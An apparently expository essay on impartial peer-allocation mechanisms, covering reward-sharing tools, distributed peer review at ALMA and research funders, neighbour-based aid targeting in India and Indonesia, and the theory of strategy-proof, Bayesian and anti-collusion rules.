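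Partners can still help each other under an impartial rule. If Ada and Ben each double their rating of the other's contribution, Ada's share rises from £400 to £438 and Ben's from £300 to £329, at the expense of Cai and Dev. In *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, Carvalho and Larson (2013) describe a sharing rule of their own that is strategy-proof and pays out the whole sum but is also open to collusion. As an alternative, they ask partners to predict how the group will evaluate somebody, and find that this resists collusion.

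A different average works best when partners make honest mistakes. De Clippel and colleagues simulated groups of four to six partners whose opinions scattered at random around the correct shares. All the averages were biased, but with five or six partners the arithmetic mean was the most accurate, and the geometric mean and median were almost as good. With four, the best choice depended on the size of the share.

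### The method in use

The website Spliddit has offered a version of the method that uses arithmetic means since November 2014. In a group of at least four, each user divides 100 points among the other members. *Making the World Fairer* (Shah 2017) reports that teachers used the method to grade students in group projects and companies used it to set bonuses. By then, people had used Spliddit's five tools in more than 35,000 cases, over 25,000 of them for rent and roughly 10,000 for credit, goods, chores and taxi fares combined.

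Spliddit's designers expected researchers to use the tool mainly to decide the order of authors on a paper. But a ranking by shares is not impartial, as Goldman and Procaccia acknowledge. Suppose the contributions are again 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, everybody else is honest, and Ben reports that Dev did four times as much as either Ada or Cai. Ben still gets £300, but Ada's share falls from £400 to £294, so Ben would become first author. Goldman and Procaccia still consider the tool reasonable for this purpose, though not ideal.

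There is little evidence on whether people find the results fair. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had two groups of four play a guessing game and split a $10 reward with the credit tool. They pooled these eight people's ratings with those of 47 others who had divided rent, chores or snacks. Thirty per cent of the 55 rated the fairness of their own result at 4 or less on a seven-point scale, but we can infer almost nothing about the credit tool from this.

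Companies also use simpler forms of peer reward. According to *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations*, National City Bank averaged its employees' proposals for dividing a bonus pool, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Zappos let employees award bonuses to one another.

### Deserved shares and the principal's benefit

Consensus requires payment in proportion to contribution, which is usually not what a principal in Niemeyer and Preusser's model wants. Her benefit rises in proportion to each agent's share, so she prefers to give everything to the agent with the highest peer value. If the peer values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing the money in those proportions yields a benefit of 0.30, while giving it all to Ada, whose peer value is 0.4, yields 0.40. If only the best project can use a research budget well, requiring consensus would substantially reduce the principal's benefit.

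Splitting the money makes more sense if the principal wants to pay people what they deserve and loses more from large errors than from small ones. Her objective is then not linear, so the best rule need not be an extreme point. With three equally deserving partners, for example, a one-juror rule gives the juror nothing, but the average of the three one-juror rules can give each partner a third.

Even then, consensus does not help the principal judge how much the partners know. She could use peer values to give less weight to a partner who knows little about the others' work, but de Clippel and colleagues' method counts all partners' opinions equally. If everyone overrates the partner who talks most in meetings, the reports agree, and consensus requires the principal to overpay that partner.

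## Telescope time and research grants judged by the applicants

Observatories and research funders use peer allocation on a much larger scale than Spliddit does. Their system, called distributed peer review, requires everyone who applies in a round to review some of the other applications. This spreads a workload that had become too large for panels, but it makes rivals judge each other, and most versions do not meet the DIC condition.

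### A proposal from an overloaded reviewer

The idea comes from Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*. Merrifield, an astronomer, had three weeks to assess 113 applications to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile. At twenty minutes each, that was a full working week on top of his teaching. Saari is an expert on the mathematics of voting. They proposed this procedure:

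1. The observatory sends each applicant m other proposals from the same sub-field.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order in which she thinks the community would rank them. If she misses the deadline, the observatory rejects her own proposal.
3. The observatory combines the lists. A proposal gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0.
4. Applicants whose lists match the combined order well move a few places up in it, and those whose lists match badly move a few places down.

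Merrifield and Saari simulated 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined list were about as large as this uncertainty. In another simulation, 10 per cent of the reviewers ranked at random and 5 per cent deliberately reversed their lists. The match scores separated these groups from the competent reviewers fairly well.

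The match score is

Q = 1 − D / ⌊m²/2⌋,

where D adds up how many places each proposal on the applicant's list is from its position in the combined order, and ⌊m²/2⌋ is the largest possible total, rounded down. A perfect match gives 1 and a reversed list gives 0.

Under this procedure Ada can improve her own position by ranking a close rival last, since he loses points and she may overtake him. The bonus makes this riskier, but it also gives her a reason to hide what she knows. Suppose everyone else ranks four proposals in the order Ben, Cai, Dev, Eve, but Ada has found an error in Ben's calculations that the others missed. Her honest list is Cai, Dev, Eve, Ben, so D is 6 and Q is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, which is below the 0.3 that Merrifield and Saari suggest as a possible threshold for moving an applicant down. If she instead copied the list she expects from the others, she would score 1 and move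 up.

They also suggest leaving each applicant's list out of the combined order when computing her score. That stops her from pulling the consensus towards her own list, but her score still depends on her report, so the rule is not DIC.

Merrifield and Saari thought no rule could fully prevent tactical reviewing, and cited the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on tactical voting. But that theorem covers voters who may rank the outcomes in any order. Applicants who care only about their own proposals have much simpler preferences, which is why there are dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DIC) rules that use their reports.

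The US National Science Foundation tried the procedure, including the bonus, in its sensors programme in 2013. Each applicant reviewed seven other proposals. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar pilot in 2016 but did not publish the results, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), which describes an experiment at ESO.

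### Telescopes

In 2014 the Gemini Observatory compared applicants' rankings of Canadian-led proposals with those of its ordinary committee. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the two. But the proposals that the committee rated highest were not in the trial, and one applicant declined to take part, expecting to get time anyway. Gemini later adopted distributed review for a fast channel limited to 10 per cent of its observing time.

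The largest test of review by applicants is at the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio telescope in Chile. By 2019 ALMA needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, and each reviewer read about 100 proposals. It moved most proposals to distributed review in 2021 and nearly all in 2022. Each team now names one member to rank ten proposals, and each proposal receives ten rankings. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 reviews of 1,595 proposals. Applicants rated 73 per cent of the comments in the 2021 round as helpful (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*).

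Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compare five rounds of distributed review with eight rounds of panels. Their measure of agreement is how often two reviewers put the same two proposals in the same order. A coin toss would give 50 per cent:

| Reviewers | Agreement on the order of two proposals |
|---|---|
| Applicants' reviewers | 56–57% |
| Panel members before discussion | 56–57% |
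| Panel members after discussion | 63–71% |

Reviewers drawn from the applicant teams agree about as much as panel members did before they met. About 26 per cent of proposals are ranked first by at least one of their ten reviewers and last by another. Panel members agree more after discussion, but this does not show that their judgements become more accurate. The switch from panels to review by applicants was also not a controlled experiment, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time.

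Agreement of 56.5 per cent is low. If there were a true order of merit, and each reviewer independently ranked any given pair correctly with the same probability, that probability would be only about 68 per cent. Having ten reviews per proposal partly compensates for this.

ALMA's procedure is not DIC, since a reviewer can lower a rival who would otherwise finish just ahead of her, but she has little to gain by doing so. In 2022 ALMA combined the rankings of 1,707 proposals into one list. A reviewer whose team had one proposal could lower at most nine of the ten she ranked, because lowering some raises at least one other. She could therefore climb at most nine places, which would help only if she would otherwise have finished no more than nine places below the cut-off.

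ALMA could remove even this incentive with the credible subset mechanism, in which a lottery gives an equal chance to every proposal that could have reached the top k. ALMA accepts roughly 256 of the 1,707 proposals, or 15 per cent. If all proposals needed the same amount of time, each of the best 256 would have a 256/266 chance of acceptance, or 96 per cent.

### Research funders

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used both distributed review and its usual panel to judge the same 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall et al., 2025) evaluates the results. Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators, reports in a talk that 323 applicants wrote 1,387 reviews, four or five each. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores, and funded every proposal that either process recommended.

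The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were the same. Two random selections of this size would share fewer than one on average. Eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver...*, a summary by the Research on Research Institute, which ran the study with the foundation. So the two processes agreed reasonably well about which proposals were competitive but much less about which of those were best.

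The applicants' ranking was not very stable either. Stafford and his colleagues resampled the reviews 500 times to see how a slightly different set would change the result. On average, 5.5 of the ten chosen proposals were chosen again, and no proposal was chosen every time. The panel might have been just as unstable, but it was run only once, so its stability could not be checked.

Distributed review took about six weeks, against 13 or 14 for the panel. It used 1,763 hours of researchers' time, compared with about 279 for the panel and the foundation's staff. Each reviewer did less work under distributed review, however, because the 279 hours fell on a dozen people.

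A trimmed mean limits the effect of a hostile review but does not make the procedure DIC. Suppose Ada would honestly give Ben an 8, and nine other reviewers give him three 6s, three 7s and three 8s. If she gives him a 1, his plain average falls from 7.1 to 6.4. If the foundation drops the highest and lowest scores, his average falls from 7.13 to 6.88, which could still lose him a grant.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, first tried distributed review for fellowships on how AI is changing science. Each applicant reviewed about eight other applications. The UK Metascience Unit (2025) found in *A year in metascience* that the process was about three months shorter, or 53 to 65 per cent faster, than typical UKRI calls. The consistency of the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Averaging alone would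 produce this increase if a single reviewer's consistency is about 0.18, so more reviews help mainly by cancelling out noise in individual scores.

In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe reports that 66.2 per cent of applicants surveyed disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application.

UKRI used applicants' reviews to choose which proposals in a £5 million biology scheme should go to an expert panel, according to its *Distributed Peer Review* survey page. Since October 2026 it has been using distributed review more for suitable calls with many applicants, as one of eight measures to speed up decisions and adapt to AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that observers attribute the high volume of applications partly to AI, which makes them easier to write, and partly to tighter research budgets.

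### Evidence that reviewers mark down their rivals

Laboratory experiments and company records show that people misreport when they gain from it. In 2016 Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing published an experiment in which players made images on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's submissions. In some sessions the successful artists had to share a prize, so each acceptance cost the others money. This competition made reviews less fair and reviewers agreed less. It also made the images more varied and led reviewers to reject more of them. The accepted images were no better on average, according to 23,627 independent ratings from online workers, because reviewers also rejected more good work.

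In a 2010 paper, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm reported on an office tournament in which participants prepared letters and envelopes for pay. A prize for the best worker raised effort when nobody could interfere with the result. When participants assessed one another's output, they understated it, and they worked less hard because they expected others to do the same.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. Huang et al. studied performance reviews at a professional services firm in China where colleagues' ratings influenced promotion. Raters marked down colleagues who had already met the objective requirements for promotion and overrated those who had not. A self-interested rater would do this, since only the qualified colleagues were immediate rivals. The generous ratings may also have helped disguise the harsh ones.

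In the Volkswagen trial, interviews turned up some evidence of gaming, and one successful applicant said that "the pettiness is embedded within the process".

ALMA's figures give a rough upper limit on one kind of gaming. If a share s of reviewers reversed their lists and the rest agreed 56.5 per cent of the time, overall agreement would be

0.5 + 0.065 × (1 − 2s)².

If 20 per cent of reviewers did this, agreement would drop to 52.3 per cent, well below what ALMA observes. If 5 per cent did, it would drop to 55.3 per cent, which would be hard to notice. A reviewer who moves only one close rival to the bottom would barely affect agreement. ALMA's data rule out widespread sabotage if its applicants are otherwise as good at reviewing as its panel members were, but they cannot rule out a few targeted low rankings.

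### Penalties

Every scheme described here that has a deadline rejects the proposals of applicants who don't send their reviews. This is compatible with the DIC condition, because an applicant's chance of selection depends on whether she reviews but not on what she writes.

Britain allots time on its public AI computers through distributed review, with each applicant reviewing up to five proposals. The government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, provides for no separate pools of applicants, but warns that consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores will lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own application. This penalty makes sabotage risky, but it also gives an applicant who honestly finds all five proposals weak a reason to score them generously. A careful saboteur can still write a plausible justification for a low score, or lower only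 one rival's score.

### Two pools that judge each other

UKRI's main safeguard is to divide the applications into two pools. Under *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), UKRI's rules for a current call, each team reviews six to ten applications from the other pool. UKRI then ranks the applications within each pool by average score, so no team scores an application it is ranked against.

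Applicants are split into two pools, and each pool judges the other's applications. With only one grant, the funder would have to decide in advance which pool could win it, so the other pool would be an ordinary jury. With several grants, members of both pools can win.

Dividing applicants into pools works only if the funder also fixes how many grants each pool gets. If the funder instead merges the two rankings and funds the ten proposals with the highest average scores, Ada, in pool A, can give low scores to everyone she reviews in pool B. Each proposal she pushes out of the top ten makes room for another, possibly her own. UKRI (2025) told applicants in the fellowship trial that they would not be competing with the people they reviewed, but its rules did not specify whether the "final ranking" by average score was a single ranking or one for each pool.

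The 2026 rules state more clearly that UKRI assigns applications to three tiers based on their ranking within their pool. But they don't fix the number of grants per pool, and UKRI may then balance the portfolio by research area, region and type of organisation. If Ada and Ben are in different pools but both work on low-energy chips, and UKRI wants only one such project, a low score from Ada could remove Ben from the top tier and leave the grant to her. A funder can avoid this by balancing within each pool.

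UKRI also has moderators who can exclude unjustified reviews, and an allocation algorithm that prevents two applicants from reviewing each other. The algorithm addresses collusion, which the DIC condition does not cover. Two applicants who agree to praise each other can both gain even when neither could gain alone.

### What fixed quotas cost

Splitting applicants into pools at random may not divide the best ones evenly. Suppose a funder splits 100 applicants at random into two pools of 50 and gives ten grants to each pool. Even if the scores rank everyone correctly, on average 1.6 of the 20 best applicants miss out because their pool has more than ten of the best, and weaker applicants from the other pool get those grants.

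If a funder splits applicants at random into two pools with one grant each, the two best applicants are in the same pool almost half the time, and one of them gets no grant. The loss in quality can be much larger if the pools are not random, for instance if the funder puts physicists in one and chemists in the other in a year when the physicists are stronger.

The quotas can instead depend on the reviews, as in Exact Dollar Partition, a cluster mechanism by Aziz and colleagues. Each reviewer divides one point among applicants outside their own cluster, and each cluster's share of the grants depends on the points its members receive. The name refers to the problem of dividing a dollar.

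This requires at least three clusters. With only two, A and B, every reviewer in A has to give her whole point to B, so B's total always equals the size of A, and the quotas are fixed regardless of the reviews.

Suppose there are twelve applicants in three clusters of four, and six grants. Ada is in cluster A. The reviews give these totals:

| Cluster | Points | Exact quota | Grants for certain | Chance of one more |
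|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2.40 | 2 | 40% |
| B | 5.1 | 2.55 | 2 | 55% |
| C | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1 | 5% |

Five grants are certain, and a lottery with the chances in the last column allots the sixth.

If the funder instead gave the sixth grant to the cluster with the largest fraction, B would get it. Ada could then move half a point from B to C, changing their quotas to 2.30 and 1.30. Cluster A would then have the largest fraction and get a third grant, which might go to her. With the lottery, A's chance of a third grant stays at 40 per cent whatever Ada does.

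The mechanism did better than fixed quotas in simulations by Aziz and colleagues, but its quotas adjust only partly. For example, suppose there are three clusters of 40 applicants each and 12 grants for 12 outstanding proposals, eight in cluster A and two each in B and C. Each reviewer sees a representative sample of proposals from the other two clusters.

- With fixed quotas, A gets 4 grants.
- If reviewers give an outstanding proposal three times as many points as an ordinary one, A gets 4.5 on average.
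- If they give points only to outstanding proposals, A gets 6.4.

Ordinary proposals collectively take up points in the middle case because there are so many of them. Even in the last case, A falls short of eight because its own members must give their points to B and C. So the mechanism works best if reviewers concentrate their points on a few proposals.

HirePeer, a 2020 system by Kotturi and colleagues, applied impartial rules to hiring freelancers online, with job applicants assessing one another's applications. The assessments were highly accurate, and the impartial rules were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ways of combining them. To get honest assessments, the system had to tell applicants that their assessments could not change their own chances, because explaining how the algorithm worked was not enough. Funders should therefore tell applicants about fixed quotas as well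 as pools.

### Lotteries among the top-rated proposals

In 2016 Fang and Casadevall proposed a "modified lottery" for research grants, in which reviewers identify the proposals worth funding and the funder picks winners from among them at random. They argued that review panels cannot rank the best proposals accurately, and that a lottery would reduce bias. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that a lottery saves time.

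The evidence on disagreement supports part of this argument. Svege's *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found only moderate agreement, with average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Stable differences between strict and lenient reviewers explained about 3 per cent of the variation, so correcting for them would achieve little. But scores can still contain information when agreement is low, and the UK Metascience Unit concluded from its simulations and trials that the evidence for lotteries near the funding line is still too weak to call them highly effective.

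Coe also objects that if a difference of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, the funder needs a reason why a difference of one mark, or ten, does matter. An argument from reviewers' inaccuracy gives the funder no natural cutoff between differences that matter and those that don't.

The DIC condition gives a separate reason for drawing lots, which would hold even if every reviewer could rank the proposals perfectly, but only when the applicants are the reviewers. It also answers Coe's question, because the lottery must be just wide enough that no applicant can get into it by changing her reviews. If each applicant reviews eight proposals and there are k grants, k + 8 places are enough to include all the k best. A programme with 100 grants needs 108 places, far fewer than most supporters of lotteries have in mind.

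An ordinary lottery among top-rated proposals weakens the incentive to cheat but does not remove it. Suppose a funder draws ten winners from the 40 highest-rated proposals. The applicant in 41st place can gain a 25 per cent chance of a grant by pushing one rival down. Without the lottery, the applicant in 11th place could secure a grant in the same way. To remove the incentive, the funder has to use a ranking-based lottery, which admits only applicants who would stay in the top 40 whatever they wrote. Each of them gets a 25 per cent chance, and the funder withholds the remaining chances. If each applicant can change her own rank by at most eight places, at least 32 will be eligible, and the funder will award at least eight of the ten grants on average.

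Whether this is better than separate pools depends mostly on the number of grants. The table assumes many applicants, two random pools with equal quotas, eight reviews each and scores that order all proposals correctly:

| Grants | Share of the best proposals that miss out with two pools | Share that miss out with a lottery among k + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 44% |
| 100 | 4% | 7% |
| 400 | 2% | 2% |

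When pools cause some of the best proposals to miss out, the money goes to proposals ranked just below the cutoff, whereas a lottery leaves some of the money unspent unless there is a default recipient. Pools are therefore the better choice for most grant programmes, and a funder with a few dozen awards should not adopt a lottery just to keep applicants honest.

The lottery has an advantage in fields where only a few people can judge a given proposal. If three applicants are competent to review Ada's proposal and a random split puts two of them in her pool, only the third can review it. The lottery lets all three review it and still compete for the grants. A funder who knows who the experts are can arrange the pools around them, but one who relies on applicants to identify them may not be able to.

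## Aid and business grants allotted on neighbours' word

Governments in lower-income countries often give small businesses grants or training, but only a few owners turn the help into growth. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) describe finding those owners as a central challenge for such programmes. Neighbours may know who they are and which households are poor. Economists have tested in India and Indonesia whether neighbours do know this and whether they report it honestly when money depends on it.

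### What neighbours in Amravati knew

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, worked with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India. Most were tailors, food sellers, hairdressers or grocers. The researchers put them into 274 groups of about five close neighbours. Behind a privacy screen, each owner estimated how much every group member, including herself, would gain from an extra $100, and placed each member in one of five bands relative to the wider community.

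The researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of the owners and tracked everyone's profits. Because the winners were chosen at random, the researchers could measure the return on a grant by comparing winners with losers whom the neighbours had rated alike. The published version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), estimates an average monthly return of 9.4 per cent, and of 24 to 30 per cent for the third of owners whom the neighbours rated highest. In the lower two thirds, winners did not earn detectably more than losers. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that affects one of the main tables.

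A government could instead use survey data on education, assets and past profits. Measured by household income, the third of owners who ranked highest on this data earned 13.6 per cent a month, the third ranked highest by neighbours earned 30 per cent, and the top third on both sources combined earned 38 per cent. For business profits, however, the survey data predicted slightly better than the neighbours did.

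Dominant-strategy (DIC) rules ignore what people report about themselves. In Amravati this would have lost little information, because adding an owner's own estimate to her neighbours' average did not improve the prediction of her return. Each extra neighbour's estimate did improve it, up to the four available.

### When grants depended on the answers

The owners made these estimates before anyone mentioned that answers could affect the grants. Hussam and colleagues calculate that choosing winners by the neighbours' ratings would have roughly tripled the total return, but this assumes that owners would have answered as honestly with grants at stake.

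They also tested honesty on questions about profits, income and assets. Everyone held 20 tickets for the grant draw, and the researchers told half of the groups that the member ranked highest on each question would get extra tickets. When rankings did not affect the draw, each one-percentile rise in an owner's average rank went with a 0.24-percentile rise in the true figure. When they did, the relationship was 30 per cent weaker.

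Owners tended to rank relatives and close friends too high. The researchers identified friendships by cross-reporting, asking each member who was closest to whom in the group, so they did not rely only on each owner's account of her own friendships. Some of the distortion may have been charitable, since the extra tickets went to the richest members and owners may have wanted to help poorer ones, but Hussam and colleagues do not think this explains all of it.

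The ticket rule was not DIC, because an owner who ranked a rival low became more likely to come top herself. A small change would have removed this incentive. Each owner would get one ticket for every point that the other four award her on the five-point scale, for a total of 4 to 20, and blanks would fill the urn up to 100. If the draw produced a blank, the grant would go to a randomly chosen member of a group in another part of the city. Nobody could then change her own chance, and every grant would still get used. At the average rating in Amravati, about a third of the tickets would be blanks. The draw would favour good candidates only mildly, though, since the best possible rating earns five times as many tickets as the worst.

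### Paying for honest answers

Hussam and colleagues instead offered some groups money for truthful answers. Nobody could check the answers when the owners gave them, so each owner's payment depended on how their answers compared with other owners' answers. The payment formula is called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes published in 2012.

In its simplest version each person answers a yes-or-no question and also predicts how likely another person is to say yes. Suppose the question is whether Ben's business is doing well. To score Ada's answer, the principal takes Cai's prediction y and moves it up if Ada says yes or down if she says no, in either case by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller. She then treats the result as a forecast of Dev's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Ada's score is

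1 − (forecast − Dev's answer)².

Ada also earns a score of the same kind for her own prediction.

Let Ben's business do well with probability ½, and let each neighbour's impression be right four times in five. Ada's impression is good. She does not know Cai's impression, but an honest yes gives the better forecast in either case:

| Cai's impression | Cai's prediction | Forecast if Ada says yes | Forecast if Ada says no | True chance that Dev says yes |
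|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Answering honestly raises her expected score by about 0.15, but this depends on what she believes about the others. If she expects Dev to say no whatever he thinks, she does better by saying no too.

The researchers did not explain the formula to the owners, but told them that people who reported their true beliefs would earn Rs. 100 more on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. When owners answered in private and grants were at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of their reports about others, though the estimate is imprecise (a gain of 0.14, standard error 0.08). The payments also reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did not make owners' reports about themselves more accurate.

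Half of the groups knew they would have to show their rankings to one another. This roughly doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no detectable effect when grants were.

A payment of Rs. 100 would probably not be enough to keep owners honest if a whole grant depended on their answers. The grant was worth about Rs. 6,000, so an owner who could raise her chance of getting it by two percentage points by lying would gain Rs. 120 on average. With the urn with blanks, an owner would gain nothing for herself by lying, and a small payment could then give her a reason to answer carefully.

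### Honesty that pays only on average

The payments rest on Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC). Let pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) be the probability that agent i, whose type is θᵢ, gives to the others having types θ₋ᵢ. A mechanism without payments is BIC if, for every other type θ′ᵢ that the agent could report,

Σ pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) qᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) qᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over all the types that the others could have. Under DIC, this inequality must hold for each θ₋ᵢ separately. A BIC mechanism can let a lie help an agent in some cases as long as it hurts her enough in others.

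With two agents, requiring a mechanism to be DIC can halve the principal's payoff. Suppose Ada and Ben each know one half of a fact, coded 0 or 1, and each thinks the other's half is equally likely to be either. A grant is worth 1 to the principal if it goes to Ada when the halves match or to Ben when they differ, and 0 otherwise. If the principal follows this rule, each agent expects to win with probability ½ whatever they report. Neither gains by lying, so both can report honestly, and the principal then always gets 1. Every DIC mechanism for two agents is a lottery over juries, and knowing only one half gives a juror no information about who should win, so no DIC mechanism yields more than ½.

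However, if Ada thinks that Ben's half is 1 with probability 0.6, she will report 1 whatever she knows. Kattwinkel and colleagues study contests of this kind between two agents whose types may be correlated in any way. In their example of two departments competing for a budget, the principal gains from consulting them only if one department's information also bears on the other's returns.

The principal can also check reports against an outside referee's, as in the 2023 paper by Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński. Suppose Ada and Ben are each strong with probability ½ and know only their own strength. A referee judges each of them correctly four times in five. A DIC mechanism can use only the referee's judgement, and the winner is then strong with probability 0.65. The principal can do better by also asking the candidates about themselves:

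- If the referee praises only one candidate, that candidate wins.
- If he praises both, a candidate who claims to be strong beats one who admits to being weak.
- If he praises neither, a candidate who admits to being weak beats one who claims to be strong 62.5 per cent of the time.
- If the claims are the same, she tosses a coin.

A weak candidate expects the referee to criticise him, so he has just enough reason to admit that he is weak. The winner is now strong with probability 0.68, compared with 0.75 if the principal knew everything.

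But the rule fails if weak candidates think the referee errs slightly more than one time in five, or if they think he is more likely to praise their rival than to criticise him. The principal can allow for some error by raising the 62.5 per cent to 75. Weak candidates then stay honest as long as they expect the referee to err no more than one time in three, and the winner is strong with probability 0.67. She gives up part of an already small gain to protect herself against wrong assumptions about beliefs.

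### Ranking the poor in Indonesia

Neighbours can also decide together in an open meeting. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared such meetings with an official test in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of 54 households on average. About 30 per cent of households were to receive Rp. 30,000, or roughly $3, which is a little more than a day's wage. The researchers assigned each neighbourhood at random to one of three methods:

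- **Means test.** Officials recorded 49 things they could easily observe, such as the type of roof, a motorbike or the household head's schooling, and used them to predict how much the household spent per person.
- **Community ranking.** Residents met and ordered index cards with the households' names along a string from poorest to richest.
- **Hybrid.** Residents ranked everyone, and officials then applied the means test to the lowest-ranked households.

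The researchers counted an error when a household spending less than about $2 a day per person got nothing, or when a richer household got the money. The means test misclassified 30 per cent of households, and each of the other methods misclassified about 33 per cent. Most of the extra errors involved households near the poverty line. In a simulation with payments of Rp. 100,000 a month, the size of Indonesia's national programme, the means test cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the community ranking cut it to 32.0 per cent. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

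Residents were much happier with the community ranking than with the means test. Complaint boxes held about 60 per cent fewer complaints, and the ranking cost $65 per village instead of $146, not counting residents' time.

Residents also seem to have meant something different by poverty. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched other rankings of the same households, where 1 is a perfect match:

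| Compared with | Means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Rankings by other villagers in a private survey | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Households' ratings of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For example, residents considered widows' households poorer than others that spent the same. Even when reports are honest, the principal therefore has to decide whether to help those who spend least or those whom the village considers poorest.

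Alatas and colleagues also looked for favouritism by local leaders. In half of the villages that held meetings, at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head could attend, but this did not change the error rate. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money under community ranking than under the means test. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and residents ranked the early households more accurately than the late ones because they grew tired.

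The meetings were not DIC, because a household could improve its own chance of being paid by arguing that others were richer. But residents had little reason to try, since only a day's wage was at stake and nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid. The experiment did not test how they would behave if a year's income support depended on the ranking.

Splitting the village into two halves that rank each other, with fixed quotas, would remove the incentive to misreport. But with 54 households and 16 payments, about 1.3 of the 16 poorest would miss out on average, even if both halves ranked perfectly. About 5 per cent of households would then be misclassified, which is more than the three-percentage-point difference between the methods in the experiment. I expect the split to be worthwhile only where the payments are large enough to tempt people to misreport.

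### Favours for friends

A rule that is DIC for people who care only about themselves does not stop favouritism. In the urn with blanks, Ada cannot change her own chance of a grant, but she can still give her brother top marks. She can also mark down strangers in her group to help a friend in the group that receives the leftover grants.

Bloch and colleagues' stricter condition, under which agents also cannot help friends or harm enemies, rules this out. If the planner knows who is neutral towards whom, she can meet this condition as follows. She asks all villagers who is needy. Ada qualifies if everyone neutral towards her calls her needy. To set Ada's chance, the planner repeats the test for each other villager, but counts only the answers of people neutral towards both that villager and Ada. If m people pass, including Ada, her chance is 1/m.

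Only people neutral towards Ada can affect her chance, so nobody can help a friend or harm an enemy. Using fewer votes can only let more people pass, so each m is at least the number who qualify when all neutral votes count. The chances therefore never add up to more than 1.

Bloch and colleagues study societies where a friend's friend is a friend, an enemy's enemy is a friend and a friend's enemy is an enemy. They show that in such a village of at least four people, the planner can always find a needy villager exactly when everyone is friends with everyone else or the village contains at least three groups with no ties of friendship or enmity between them. Three unconnected families are enough because for any two people there is someone neutral towards both. The planner cannot always find a needy villager in a village of two families, whether they are feuding or unconnected.

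Four people are enough to show why a planner who does not know the relationships cannot always find a needy villager. Consider two situations:

- Only Ada is needy, Ada and Ben are enemies, and everyone else is neutral.
- Only Dev is needy, Cai and Dev are enemies, and everyone else is neutral.

If everyone reports the situation with Ada, she must win for certain. If she alone switches to reporting the situation with Dev, she still wins, because her own report cannot affect her chance. If Ben then switches too, Ada must still win, because if her chance fell, he would have harmed his enemy by lying. Ada and Ben now report the situation with Dev, while Cai and Dev still report the situation with Ada.

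We can also reach the same four reports by starting with everyone reporting the situation with Dev. He must win then, and he still wins if he switches his report and if his enemy Cai then switches too. So under these four reports both Ada and Dev are certain to win, although there is only one grant.

The planner has to accept a less accurate rule. One option is to draw a villager at random and let him choose the recipient, first among his friends, then among neutral people, and among enemies only if he has nobody else. Another is to draw two candidates at random and let the others vote between them. Suppose each villager is needy with probability 0.3. A recipient drawn at random is then needy 30 per cent of the time, and the winner of the vote at most 51 per cent. A chooser with one friend does no better than a random draw, but one with five friends picks a needy recipient 83 per cent of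 the time.

### Agreements between neighbours

If the rule must also prevent any two agents from making a deal that helps one without hurting the other, the principal has to ignore all reports. Suppose that under a DIC rule Ben has a better chance when Ada reports s than when she reports t. When t is the truth, the two can agree that she reports s. Ben gains and Ada loses nothing, since her own report cannot affect her chance.

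The conclusion is less pessimistic if people join a deal only when they gain from it themselves. A jury then resists deals unless candidates pay jurors, because a juror can never win and a candidate has nothing else to offer. The urn with blanks is still vulnerable, because if Ada and Ben each raise the other's mark from 3 to 5, both gain two tickets.

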